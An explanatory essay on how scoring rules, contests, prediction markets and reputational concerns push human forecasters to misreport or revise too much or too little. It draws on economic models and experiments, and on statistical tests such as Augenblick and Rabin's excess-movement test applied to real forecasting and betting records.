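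Since 2024, Metaculus has used a compromise that divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, which measures how much better her logarithmic scores were than other people's. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain applied this formula to past tournaments in *New Tournament Scoring* and found that the best forecaster would have received 21% of the prize money on average, compared with 41% under the old system.

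The expected value of a squared total is the square of the total's average plus the total's variance, so squaring gives forecasters some reason to gamble. For a good forecaster, this matters less as the number of questions grows, because the squared average grows much faster than the variance. Metaculus accordingly calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. A forecaster who expects a total near zero still has reason to gamble, because she could win a share of the prize and would lose nothing from a bad result.

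### Do many questions make contestants honest?

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking a large number of questions doesn't always remove the incentive to misreport in ordinary winner-take-all contests, though the people who run them often assume it does. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% each time. She is so far ahead that her main concern is to avoid an upset, so she should report something between the true probability and 50%.

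Suppose she can predict each event with 90% confidence. Her rivals' average Brier score is always 0.25. If she reports 90% for the outcome she expects, she beats them as long as she is wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions. Reporting only 70% raises that limit to 40%. Monroe and colleagues proved that with 32 or more questions, reporting 70% is better for her than any set of reports close to the truth.

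But the gain is tiny. With 32 questions, she would lose about one contest in 1,200 if she reported honestly and fewer than one in 100,000 if she hedged. A forecaster who values honesty at all, or who doesn't do the calculation, would probably report 90%.

Monroe and colleagues also found that more questions help when two forecasters are evenly matched and uncertain enough about each other's reports. Both should then stay close to the truth. The largest distortion that could be worthwhile shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions. But if one forecaster is even slightly more skilled, a long enough contest will separate their scores, and they will no longer be evenly matched.

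With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, so each again has a reason to extremize. Monroe and colleagues conjectured that this is usual in real contests, where a group of good forecasters compete at the top and weaker ones have even more reason to gamble.

### Traders who can trade again

On a site that shows everyone's forecasts, rivals can copy a forecaster's informed update. If her reward depends on beating them, she loses part of her advantage by publishing promptly. Daily scoring gives her a reason to update at once, but she may gain more by waiting.

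Economists have studied this problem most closely in prediction markets. In Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, the market displays a probability that any trader can change. For each change, the trader receives the score of her new probability minus the score of the one she replaced, once the outcome is known. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) explained that honesty is best for a trader who ignores how her trade will affect her later profits. A trader who can trade again has to consider those profits.

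*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert should hide what she knows. She and the public estimate a number that will be announced on Wednesday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees two different clues can average them to get the exact answer. The expert receives a clue on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday.

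If she reveals her first clue, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue will differ from it and the public will work out the answer before she can. That leaves her only a 25% chance of announcing it herself on Tuesday. If she says nothing on Sunday, she will have seen three clues by Tuesday, with a 75% chance that they are not all the same. Under the logarithmic score and most others, that higher chance is worth more than any profit she could make on Sunday.

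A trader may also do better by lying. *Bluffing and strategic reticence in prediction markets* calls this bluffing, and calls hiding information reticence. Suppose the market stands at 50% and a trader believes 60%. Under the Brier score, moving the market straight to 60% earns her an expected 0.01. If she instead moves it down to 40%, she expects to lose 0.03. But if another trader takes that move as evidence against the event and lowers the market to 30%, she can raise it to 60% for an expected gain of 0.09. Her total is 0.06, six times what honesty would have earned, and the extra 0.05 comes from the other trader's expected loss.

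Bluffing won't always work, because sensible traders will suspect it. Whether honesty is best depends on how the traders' clues are related. Chen and colleagues found that, under the logarithmic score, honest and immediate trading is the only equilibrium if the clues are related only through the outcome, as when two pollsters make unrelated errors. If the clues are unrelated to begin with, like two separate coin flips that together decide the outcome, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite time. Ban found that the Brier score never makes repeated forecasts honest when the clues follow normal or lognormal distributions. His remedy is to shrink the reward for later forecasts, which discourages waiting. It works in these settings unless the clues are perfectly correlated.

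### The marks left in a revision history

Each of these schemes should leave a different pattern if forecasters respond to it:

| What earns the reward | Best policy | Expected pattern of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | Be honest once | Few later revisions, or revisions unrelated to the news |
| Last forecast | Be honest at the end | Arbitrary early numbers, then a correction just before the deadline |
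| Every day's forecast, with fixed weights | Update fully and at once | Prompt revisions that satisfy the martingale property, if the forecaster also updates correctly |
| Every day's forecast, averaged only until the question resolves | Exaggerate events that could happen soon | A high start, then a steep fall if nothing happens |
| Finishing first, when behind | Exaggerate toward 0% or 100% | Late jumps away from the consensus |
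| Finishing first, when far ahead | Move toward rivals' forecasts | Late moves toward the consensus without any news |
| Moving a market that one can trade in again | Hide or misstate early information | Early moves that are missing, too small or in the wrong direction, then a large move after others have traded |

Bias can produce some of the same patterns. Lichtendahl and Winkler noted that extremizing makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, so an observer who sees too many forecasts of 95% can't tell whether the cause is overconfidence or strategy. Knowing the rankings on the day of each revision helps, because an overconfident forecaster has no particular reason to become more extreme after falling to third place, or to move back toward the consensus after taking a large lead.

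Only the market's reward easily explains Bob's slow decline from 75% to 70% and onward. A daily score would penalize him for each day of delay, and a contest would give him no reason to approach his true belief in small steps. If a forecaster with a proper daily score revises as Bob does, the likelier explanations are that he updates too slowly or cares about something the score leaves out, such as his reputation.

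## What a concern for reputation does to revisions

Bob worries that people will trust him less if his forecasts jump around. Suppose that each month he wants his published forecast *r* to be close to his belief *p*, but also close to *r*₀, the last forecast he published. He might then choose the *r* that minimizes

$$(r-p)^2+\lambda\,(r-r_0)^2$$

This formula is a made-up illustration, simpler than any of the economists' models that follow. The first term is the amount that misreporting adds to his expected Brier score. The second is the embarrassment of changing his forecast in public, and *λ* is the weight he puts on it. The minimum is at

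$$r=\frac{p+\lambda r_0}{1+\lambda}$$

If *λ* is 4, Bob's last forecast was 75% and his belief is now 50%, he publishes 70%, as in Christiano's example. If his belief stays at 50%, he publishes 66% in March and 62.8% in April. Each month he closes one fifth of the remaining gap between his forecast and his belief.

An observer who knew *λ* could work out Bob's belief by rearranging the formula:

$$p=r+\lambda\,(r-r_0)$$

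For February, this gives 0.70 + 4 × (−0.05) = 0.50. But with a *λ* of 1, the same step from 75% to 70% would mean that Bob believed 65%, and with a *λ* of 9, that he believed 25%. Forecasters don't announce their *λ*, and Bob may not know his own. It is probably higher for a forecast he gave on television than for one in a footnote.

A long record would help the observer, up to a point. Bob's March revision was 80% as large as his February one, which equals *λ*/(1 + *λ*) when *λ* is 4. News will disturb that ratio on any single question, but across many questions Bob's next revision should average 80% of his last one, as long as his beliefs have the martingale property. However, an honest but biased forecaster whose belief moved only a fifth of the way toward what the evidence justified each month would also appear to have a *λ* of 4.

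The results also depend on the form of the penalty. Because the change is squared, small changes carry almost no penalty, so Bob takes many small steps. If every change carried the same penalty of 0.04, whatever its size, he would keep his forecast until it was more than 20 points from his belief, then move it all the way at once. This resembles the single late drop that Christiano thought was worse than a gradual decline. In the formula, Bob also looks only one month ahead. If he planned for a question that would stay open indefinitely, he would go to about 65% in February, because a bigger step now would spare him some embarrassment later.

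### Why forecasters copy each other

The formula assumes that revising a forecast is embarrassing. Economists have tried to explain this reputational pressure by starting from the audience, which can't observe a forecaster's ability and has to infer it from her published forecasts, other people's forecasts and the outcome.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) model two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Each has private information, which is useful if the manager is smart and noise otherwise, but neither knows whether they are smart. Smart managers tend to receive the same information because, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, they "observe a piece of the same truth". If the second manager disagrees with the first, people will suspect that at least one of them isn't smart. If she copies him and both turn out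 to be wrong, they share the blame. She may therefore copy him and ignore her own information.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying doesn't usually require smart people to have similar information. Their argument also applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose everyone starts with a 55% chance of a recession. Alice and Bob each have a private indicator that is right 60% of the time, and the two indicators' errors are unrelated. Alice's indicator points to a recession, so she publishes 65%. Bob's indicator points the other way and cancels hers, so his honest forecast is 55%.

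However, a recession is still more likely than not. People will later judge Bob's indicator by whether it was right, so he wants them to think it pointed to a recession, whether or not it did. Once his readers understand this, they learn nothing from him and stay at 65%, so he might as well repeat Alice's number.

If everyone had started at exactly 50%, Bob's conflicting evidence would have left him at 50%, and he would have gained nothing by pretending. Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions limited them to this special case, which is why the managers in their model needed similar information.

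People can also copy each other honestly. An investor who cares only about profit may follow someone else because that person's choice outweighs her own evidence. An observer who sees only whether she invested can't tell her apart from someone protecting a reputation. Published probabilities could reveal more, because an honest Bob would publish 55% and only a strategic one would publish 65%. But the observer would need to know what Bob's indicator showed.

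### Bold at first, stubborn later

A forecaster can also damage her reputation by disagreeing with her own earlier forecasts. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) modeled a manager who adjusts an investment as she learns more about it and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates what she has learned, but eventually she becomes too reluctant to respond to new information.

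The reason is easiest to see from what honest forecasters would do. Imagine two of them forecasting inflation, both starting with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1 percentage point. Each gets one clue a month. The able forecaster's clues are typically off by half a point and the other's by a full point. Since an honest forecaster's expected movement equals her expected reduction in variance, we can calculate the typical size of their revisions:

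| Revision | Able forecaster | Less able forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 points | 0.71 points |
| Second | 0.30 points | 0.41 points |
| Third | 0.18 points | 0.29 points |

An able forecaster revises more at first because her information is better, and less later because she has less left to learn. A forecaster who wants to seem able should therefore make her first revision too large and her later ones too small. She has no stake in the starting forecast, so abandoning it doesn't hurt her reputation, but a large revision later amounts to admitting that her earlier information was poor.

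In this model, Bob would overreact to the first news about a recession and underreact to the rest, so his stickiness should depend on when we look. An observer who averaged all his revisions together might find them about the right size.

### Toward the consensus or away from it

It isn't obvious whether a concern for reputation pulls forecasters toward their colleagues or pushes them away. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared honest forecasters with those who want to look well informed and those who want to win a contest.

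Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2% on the basis of public information. A forecaster's own research points to 4%, and it is exactly as reliable as the public information. Her honest forecast is 3%. In general, if *τ* is the precision of her research (one divided by the variance of its error) and *ν* is the precision of the public estimate, the honest forecast gives her research a weight of

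$$w=\frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}$$

which is one half here.

Now suppose she wants to look well informed and her audience takes forecasts at face value. If she publishes 3%, the audience will work out that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth to be about 3%, so she thinks the estimate from her research was probably too high. She would look better if people thought her research had pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 3% would publish 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5%. The weight on her research falls from *w* to *w*², or one quarter.

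A contest has the opposite effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen considered a very large one, in which the forecasters closest to the truth share the prize. More of her rivals will be right if growth is near 2% than if it is far away. Moving slightly above 3% hardly reduces her chance of being right, but it noticeably reduces the number of people she would have to share with. When every contestant reasons like this, each gives her own research a weight of

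$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau}{2\nu}$$

which is about 0.62 in this case, so she publishes 3.24%.

When research produces findings like hers, growth averages 3%. The reputational forecast of 2.5% is therefore half a point too close to the consensus on average, while the contest forecast is about a quarter of a point too far from it. The two motives produce errors of opposite sign.

The first of these results holds only if the audience takes forecasts at face value. If people know that forecasters shade toward the consensus, they will correct for it, and she will have a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that no stable arrangement lets the audience recover her research exactly. In the simplest stable arrangement that conveys anything, she reveals only whether her research was above or below 2%, by forecasting either 2.56% or 1.44%. Each forecast is right on average,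 so an observer who looks for bias will find none, even though it leaves out most of her information. The model covers only a single forecast, but if she kept reporting this way, she would probably leave her forecast unchanged for long periods and then change it sharply, rather like the inflation forecasters Baley and Turen studied.

The shading also depends on the forecaster not knowing how good she is. Honest forecasts by talented forecasters vary more around the consensus, so someone who knows her own ability has a reason to exaggerate her differences from it to look talented. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggested, following earlier research, that younger people should be cautious because they haven't yet learned how able they are, and that older people should be bold. They cited a 2002 study by Owen Lamont, in which older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus.

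I don't think Lamont's finding refutes Prendergast and Stole's model, although it looks like the reverse of their title. Their manager becomes stubborn over the course of a single project, whereas Lamont compared people at different points in their careers. Even a sixty-year-old economist has no earlier answer to defend when starting to forecast a new question.

An audience can remove the distortion by committing in advance to judge forecasters only by the size of their errors, as a daily score does. Reporting the honest 3% is then the forecaster's best choice again. But employers and readers can't easily promise to ignore everything else they know.

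### When changing one's mind looks good

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, showed that a large revision can sometimes help a forecaster's reputation. If audiences always thought less of people who changed their minds, a large revision would at least be a sign of honesty, because the forecaster would be accepting harm to their reputation by making it.

In Li's model, a consultant reports whether a project is good or bad, then receives better information and makes a final report. Some consultants are smart and the rest are mediocre, and each knows which kind he is. The employer eventually learns whether the project was good. If everyone reports honestly, the employer thinks most highly of a consultant who was right both times, followed by one who changed from wrong to right, one who changed from right to wrong, and one who was wrong both times.

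One of Li's examples shows how damaging the wish to be right twice can be. Only one consultant in a thousand is smart. A smart consultant's first information is right 95% of the time, and his second is always right. A mediocre consultant's first information is worthless, but his second is right 90% of the time. When the two conflict, the mediocre consultant repeats his first report half the time.

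He does so because almost all smart consultants are right from the start. If he switches, he will probably be right but will look like someone who began with a mistake. If he sticks, he has a 10% chance of looking smart. Sticking reduces the accuracy of mediocre consultants' final reports from 90% to 70%, even though they have good information and almost nobody is smart. If smart consultants' first information were right only 90% of the time, the incentive to stick would disappear and everyone would report honestly.

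Before the truth comes out, consistency still suggests that a consultant in this example is smart. A smart consultant gives the same answer twice 95% of the time and a mediocre one 75% of the time. Consistency would suggest the opposite only if mediocre consultants stuck to their first report in more than 90% of conflicts. Li found that they may do so when an outstanding reputation is disproportionately valuable, as it might be for someone who forecasts wars or financial crises. Mediocre consultants then gamble that their first report was right, while smart ones trust their new information and switch, so an observer should think better of a consultant who changes their mind.

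This depends on smart consultants' information improving faster than mediocre ones'. If the reverse holds and the smart consultants' initial information is good enough, both kinds may repeat their first report, making the second useless. Ehrbeck and Waldmann used interest-rate forecasts to test a related idea, that weaker forecasters imitate the revisions of stronger ones.

By the same reasoning, Bob is most likely to stick at 75% if he doesn't trust his new information and would gain a great deal from having called the recession in January.

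### Choosing when to speak

Forecasters can often choose whether and when to publish a first forecast. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) modeled this choice in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*. Their forecasters are either "experts", who may privately learn how a question will turn out, or "quacks", who never learn anything. Each forecaster can make one prediction, at any time before the outcome, and wants people to believe throughout that she is an expert.

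Experts speak as soon as they know the answer. Quacks sometimes guess and sometimes keep quiet, because if only experts ever did one of these things, every quack would do it too. Some numbers help here. Suppose half of all analysts are experts, and that an expert has a 30% chance of learning the answer in the first month and, if she doesn't, a 30% chance in the second. Suppose also that rewards rise with the square of the odds that an analyst is an expert. The audience should then judge her as follows:

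| What the analyst does | Chance that she is an expert, before the outcome | The same chance if she was right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts in the first month | 48% | 64% |
| Predicts in the second month | 45% | 62% |
| Never predicts | 51% after one month, 54% after two | – |

A wrong prediction reduces the chance to zero, since experts speak only when they know.

Every prediction initially lowers the analyst's reputation from its starting level of 50%, while silence raises it. If predicting didn't lower reputation, too many quacks would guess, and predictions would lose their credibility. Correct predictions are rewarded most when they come early, because otherwise experts would wait and let silence raise their reputation before they revealed the answer. Quacks guess only because a top reputation is so valuable. Smirnov and Starkov found that when rewards rise less steeply with reputation,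 analysts generally all have to predict on the same date.

The model therefore predicts that early forecasts are more informative. Studies of company earnings forecasts have found this, though it could also be explained by later analysts copying the first one. Smirnov and Starkov also discussed a 2010 model by Ilan Guttman, in which competent analysts may take longer because they have more to learn. A late first forecast is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster unless we know how information on that question arrives.

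Once a forecaster has published, reputation gives her a different reason to wait before revising. *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, by Halac and Kremer, models managers who learn privately about their projects and may put off quitting a failing one because quitting would admit failure. A forecaster who no longer believes her published 75% is in a similar position.

A forecaster concerned for her reputation may wait to lower her forecast until doing so would be less embarrassing. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* describes a similar pattern among managers. When a shock forces some good managers to give up their projects, others can give up at the same time without looking especially bad. Forecasters behaving this way would leave their forecasts unchanged through months of mildly bad news, then revise them together after one dramatic headline.

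Honest forecasters also revise together when they read the same headline, but their revisions should be smaller than those of forecasters who were waiting to revise with others. An honest forecaster has already taken account of the earlier news, so she responds only to the headline. A forecaster who waited also has months of earlier news to account for, so she should move further than the headline justifies. An excessive revision is difficult to measure for one event, but it would be suspicious if the same person made them repeatedly.

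### Do audiences reward consistency?

All these models depend on what audiences admire, which experiments can examine directly. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked 64 people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. Everyone knew the two counts were the same. Another 32 participants saw only the gap between each person's two estimates. Each then chose between two of these estimators for a third task, and earned more if the one they chose was accurate.

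Three quarters of the people choosing an estimator picked the one whose two estimates were closer together. The estimators had expected this. Their two estimates differed by an average of 17.3, compared with 53.8 in a control group of 72 people who were not up for selection.

In the control group, people with smaller gaps were more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable sign of skill. In the group competing for selection, this relationship disappeared. People without much skill had learned to look consistent, and the audience was rewarding consistency even though it no longer indicated skill. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, the published version of the research, Falk and Zimmermann (2017) emphasized that people value consistency because it is linked with skill.

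I wouldn't take this as proof that audiences punish justified revisions. The people choosing could judge only by the gap between the two estimates, and the right answer was the same for both. A recession forecaster's readers can see that the economy has changed, and may even admire her for responding, as Slate's columnist admired Kocherlakota.

Falk and Zimmermann's second experiment did introduce new information. Participants estimated how many peas were in a bowl, which held 3,000, and earned more for accuracy. One group gave the experimenter an estimate, then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615 and could revise. The other group learned this average before giving any estimate. The group that had estimated first gave final estimates further from 2,615 and earned less as a result.

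The participants weren't being considered for jobs, so career incentives can't explain their behavior. Falk and Zimmermann attributed it to a wish to be and appear consistent, which may include appearing consistent to oneself. But writing down a number may also have made people believe it more strongly, in which case they were biased but honest. The experiment recorded only their estimates, so it can't separate the two explanations.

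Some evidence suggests that people respond to reputational incentives roughly as theory predicts. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The first result is consistent with Bob's case, where he was tempted to copy Alice because a recession was already the more likely outcome.

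### What each motive predicts

The models give an observer quite specific things to look for:

| Motive | Size of revisions | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding large changes | Too small | The same as the last revision | Prompt, in many steps |
| Avoiding any visible change | Zero, then large | Toward the forecaster's belief | Late, perhaps when others revise |
| Copying others to share the blame | Whatever matches their forecast | Toward earlier forecasters | Soon after others publish |
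| Looking like a fast learner | Too large at first, then too small | Away from the starting forecast, with little correction later | Overreaction to early news |
| Looking well informed, with a trusting audience and uncertain ability | Too small | Toward the consensus | No clear prediction |
| Looking well informed, with known ability | Too large | Away from the consensus | No clear prediction |
| Winning a large contest | Too large | Away from the consensus | No clear prediction |
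| Hoping to have been right all along | Zero when new evidence conflicts with the first forecast | None | Change delayed until the outcome |
| Passing for an expert | A prediction with no evidence behind it | Either | Often later than real experts |

Reputation and contests conflict most clearly in how they move forecasts relative to the consensus. Their effects can be opposite and, as Marinovic and colleagues noted, sometimes cancel out. A forecaster who knows she is talented may exaggerate even without a contest, so an observer who finds exaggeration can't conclude that a prize caused it.

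Exaggerated and sticky revisions also differ in what tends to follow them. In the growth example, the forecaster who raised her forecast from 2% to 2.5% should expect growth to be above 2.5%, while the contestant who raised hers to 3.24% should expect growth to be below that. The next change therefore tends to reverse an exaggerated revision and continue a sticky one. If an observer pools the records of people with different motives, these tendencies can offset each other, so a group in which everyone misreports may pass a test that each member would fail.

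## Testing a record of probability forecasts

An observer who wants to know whether Bob is sticky should therefore test his record alone before pooling it with anyone else's. She needs many of his revision histories, and how she prepares them can change the result.

### Preparing the record

She should collect every question Bob forecast whose deadline has passed, rather than every question that has resolved. Six months into a batch of year-long questions, the only resolved ones may be those where the event has already happened, and Bob's forecasts on all of them would look too low.

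Next she adds the outcome to each history as a final forecast of 0% or 100%, because few forecasters publish one. An honest forecast that an event will happen by a deadline often falls while the event hasn't happened, and jumps to 100% if it does. Without the final forecasts, the record can omit the jumps that balance these falls, and each fall would seem to predict another.

Rounding usually matters little. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding to the nearest 5% left total movement between 1% too low and 5% too high, depending on how informative the news was. Rounding to the nearest 10% added about 9% in the one case they reported. Random noise is worse because it always adds movement. If every published number contains an unrelated error with variance *σ*², the errors add an average of 2*σ*² to the movement from each revision. Errors of about 5 points add 0.005 per revision,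 so fifty revisions would roughly double the movement of a history that starts at 50%.

An unchanged forecast adds nothing to movement or to uncertainty reduction, so the observer can sample Bob's forecasts daily or monthly and expect the same balance between the two. But the sampling interval matters when she tests whether one revision predicts the next. If Bob revises monthly and she copies his forecast forward every day, long runs of zeros will separate his revisions and make them seem unrelated. She should instead compare each published revision with the previous published one.

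She also has to choose her test before she looks at the results. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give an honest and unbiased forecaster a 14% chance of failing at least one. Trying different time periods and topics as well would raise that chance further.

Finally, she needs to avoid overestimating how much evidence she has. If a thousand people forecast the same election and a scandal decides it, their histories will all contain the same surprise. Augenblick and Rabin therefore grouped forecasts by forecaster and by event when calculating the margin of error, so they didn't treat forecasts that shared either one as independent. For Bob alone, she would group by event.

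### The three tests

If a record has the martingale property, nothing in the earlier forecasts predicts the next change. Let $f$ be any number calculated from the forecasts up to time *t*. Then

$$E\big[f \times (p_t-p_{t+1})\big]=0$$

Each test uses a different $f$.

**Average drift** sets $f$ to 1 and checks whether the changes average zero:

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

The changes within a complete history add up to the outcome minus the first forecast, so the forecasts in between cancel out. Drift is therefore a good check on first forecasts but a poor check on revisions. For example, if Bob is equally sticky whether his belief rises or falls, his average drift can be zero.

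**Correlation between successive revisions** uses the previous change as $f$. The observer fits the line

$$p_{t+1}-p_t=a+b\,(p_t-p_{t-1})+\text{error}$$

and checks whether *b* is zero. A positive *b* means that revisions tend to continue, and a negative one means that they tend to reverse. For Bob, *b* should be about 0.8, the average ratio between his successive revisions. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* proposes a broader version that tries to predict the change from several earlier forecasts at once.

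**Excess movement** uses $f = 2p_t-1$. Writing $u_t$ for the uncertainty $p_t(1-p_t)$, the observer calculates

$$X=\frac{1}{n}\sum\Big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2-(u_t-u_{t+1})\Big],\qquad Z=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,X}{s}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the terms in square brackets. If *Z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the record fails at the usual 5% level. This simple formula treats each revision as separate evidence, so *s*/√*n* has to give way to a grouped margin of error when revisions share an event.

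Augenblick and Rabin also report total movement divided by total uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement, regardless of the questions or how often people revised their forecasts. Movement and uncertainty reduction each have to be summed before dividing, because the average of many separate ratios can be very unstable.

### How much data the tests need

To see how often each test gives the right answer, Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who see 100 pieces of news, each of which points the right way 75% of the time. Some started at 50%, the true chance, and updated correctly. Others started at 50% but made one of four errors, and a third group updated correctly but started at 60%. The second column below shows each error applied to Bob's jobs report, which should move him from 75% to 50%. The other columns give the percentage of simulated records that failed each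 test.

| Error | Bob's new belief | Excess movement, 10 histories | 30 histories | 100 histories | Correlation, 100 histories | Drift, 100 histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction: treats news as weaker than it is | 54% | 13% | 25% | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreaction: treats news as stronger than it is | 45% | 10% | 23% | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Base-rate neglect: partly forgets the earlier belief | 49% | 9% | 25% | 70% | 24% | 3% |
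| Confirmation bias: exaggerates the earlier belief | 55% | 38% | 76% | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Wrong starting probability | – | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

These figures come from the 2019 working paper, not from the article that Augenblick and Rabin published in 2021.

Ten histories are too few to detect errors this small. Someone who updated correctly failed the excess-movement test about 6% of the time, and the underreactor was only about twice as likely to fail. With 100 histories, the underreactor was about thirteen times as likely to fail. The last row shows that the excess-movement test is barely sensitive to a wrong prior, whereas the drift test does best there. Augenblick and Rabin thought this insensitivity might be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about wrong priors.

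False alarms stayed near 5% in most of the simulations, except when the news was very informative. With news that was right 95% of the time, the excess-movement test wrongly failed correct updaters 35% of the time with 10 histories, 15% with 30 and 5% with 100. The ordinary correlation test wrongly failed 67% of samples of 100 histories even when the news was right only 75% of the time, because it assumes that all revisions are about equally variable, while revisions actually shrink as a forecast nears 0% or 100%. The correlation results in the table come from a version that corrects for this. The uncorrected version is unsuitable for probabilities.

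The number of revisions is a poor guide to whether a record is long enough. Suppose an honest forecaster revises her forecasts monthly on five year-long questions, each about an event with a 30% chance of happening. There is a 17% chance that none of the five events happens, in which case all sixty of her revisions would be downward. Each would have negative excess movement, so *Z* would seem to be strong evidence against her. Yet the total movement would be less than 0.05, because the record would contain none of the large jumps that should balance the small decreases.

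Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. In their simulations of more than 300,000 mixtures of possible revisions, this rule kept the false-alarm rate below 10% in 97% of the mixtures. For complete histories, the observer can instead add up $p_0(1-p_0)$, the expected movement of each question. This sum reaches 3 with 12 questions that start at 50%, or with 64 that start at 5%. The rule guards only against false alarms, and the table shows that even a record that meets it may give the observer little chance of detecting a small error.

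### Judging a single question

Sometimes an observer has only one history. Among histories that start at 50%, movement should average 0.25. It can exceed 5 in at most 5% of them, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lowered this cutoff to 2.69 by also limiting how much movement can vary, and another proof lowered it to 2.065. Their numerical work suggests that the true figure is about 1.31. Nine swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that.

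These cutoffs allow for any evidence an honest forecaster could see, however unusual. In the simulations, where the news was steady and 75% accurate, only about 5% of histories had a movement above 0.65. But an observer can use this lower cutoff only if they know what kind of news the forecaster saw.

There is no cutoff for too little movement, because an honest decline toward a deadline can have almost none.

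### Bob fails one test more clearly than another

Excess movement may not be the best test for Bob, even though the table suggests it is for the simulated underreactor. She discounts each piece of news and never makes up the difference, so one revision does little to predict the next. Bob does make up the difference, closing a fifth of the gap at a time, so each of his revisions helps predict the next.

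Suppose that Bob starts at 75% on many questions, and that February's news is equally likely to lower his belief to 50% or to settle the matter and raise it to 100%. No more news arrives until the question resolves. His next three published revisions are:

| Revision | Belief fell to 50% | Excess movement | Belief rose to 100% | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% → 70% | +0.025 | 75% → 80% | −0.025 |
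| Second | 70% → 66% | +0.016 | 80% → 84% | −0.024 |
| Third | 66% → 62.8% | +0.010 | 84% → 87.2% | −0.022 |

Each entry is $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$, which is positive when Bob moves toward 50% and negative when he moves away. In the first month, the two halves of his record cancel exactly. After that, the average is −0.004 and then −0.006, much smaller in magnitude than the individual entries.

The remainder is negative because well-founded beliefs become more certain on average, so forecasts that lag behind them, like Bob's, are on average too close to 50%. Adding the outcomes makes the shortfall larger but also adds a lot of noise. The observer would need about 55 questions exactly like these to have an even chance of catching Bob with the excess-movement test.

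His revisions, however, always continue in the direction they started, whether his belief fell or rose, so both halves of the record push the correlation the same way. An honest forecaster with no further news would not have made the later revisions. New information each month would make the pattern noisier, but *b* should still be near 0.8, which is easy to detect in a few dozen revisions.

When a question resolves, a jump from 62.8% to 0% or 100% is so much larger than Bob's monthly steps that a few such jumps can dominate the correlation. If every question resolves on a fixed date, as elections do, the observer can leave the final jump out of this test. She can't do that for questions that may resolve early, because the jump balances the decline in an honest forecast.

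All three tests fail to detect the forecaster Christiano thought was worse, who stays at 75% and then drops to his true belief all at once. If he always moves fully to his true belief when it is 20 points from his stated forecast, his next revision is equally likely to be up or down by about 20 points. His revisions then look just like those of an honest forecaster who gets her news in large batches.

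### What real records show

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to geopolitical forecasts that the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Don Moore and their colleagues collected between 2011 and 2014. The data contained 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 volunteers on 291 events. Movement was 20% too high, and the excess was more than four times its margin of error, even after grouping by person and event. Leaving out the outcomes would have raised the figure to 32%.

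Careless reporting is unlikely to be the cause of the excess movement. Random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when the forecast was near 50% to produce this much of it. Forecasters with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 among all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

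A lasting trait could be a bias or a habit of showing off. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate, though some may have wanted to impress people. The result is evidence against the idea that most of them were like Bob, because stickiness across many questions should produce too little movement. Some may still have been sticky, since a larger number who overreacted could have outweighed them in the average.

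Two other records didn't come from individual forecasters. One is from the baseball site Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, using the results of past games that had reached a similar situation. Across 11,753 games, its ratio was 0.93, meaning the estimates moved 7% too little, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (*Z* was 9.4 in size). Augenblick and Rabin suggested that the game may have changed. If teams leading 3–1 in the ninth inning used to win 90% of the time and now always win, an algorithm that relies on old games will be too cautious. The size of *Z* therefore isn't evidence of motive, since an algorithm has no reputation to protect and even a slightly outdated method will fail the test if the record is large enough.

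The other record came from Betfair, a British betting exchange, where prices on 286,257 sporting events had a ratio of 1.05. Removing the smallest trades lowered it to 1.01. Because the ratio is an average, it can be this close to the ideal of 1 even when the prices contain errors that offset each other.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, grouped sports betting and stock-index option prices by how much time remained before the outcome. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. The researchers plotted average movement in each period against average uncertainty reduction. If updating were correct, the points would fall on a line through zero with a slope of 1. The actual line started above zero and was flatter.

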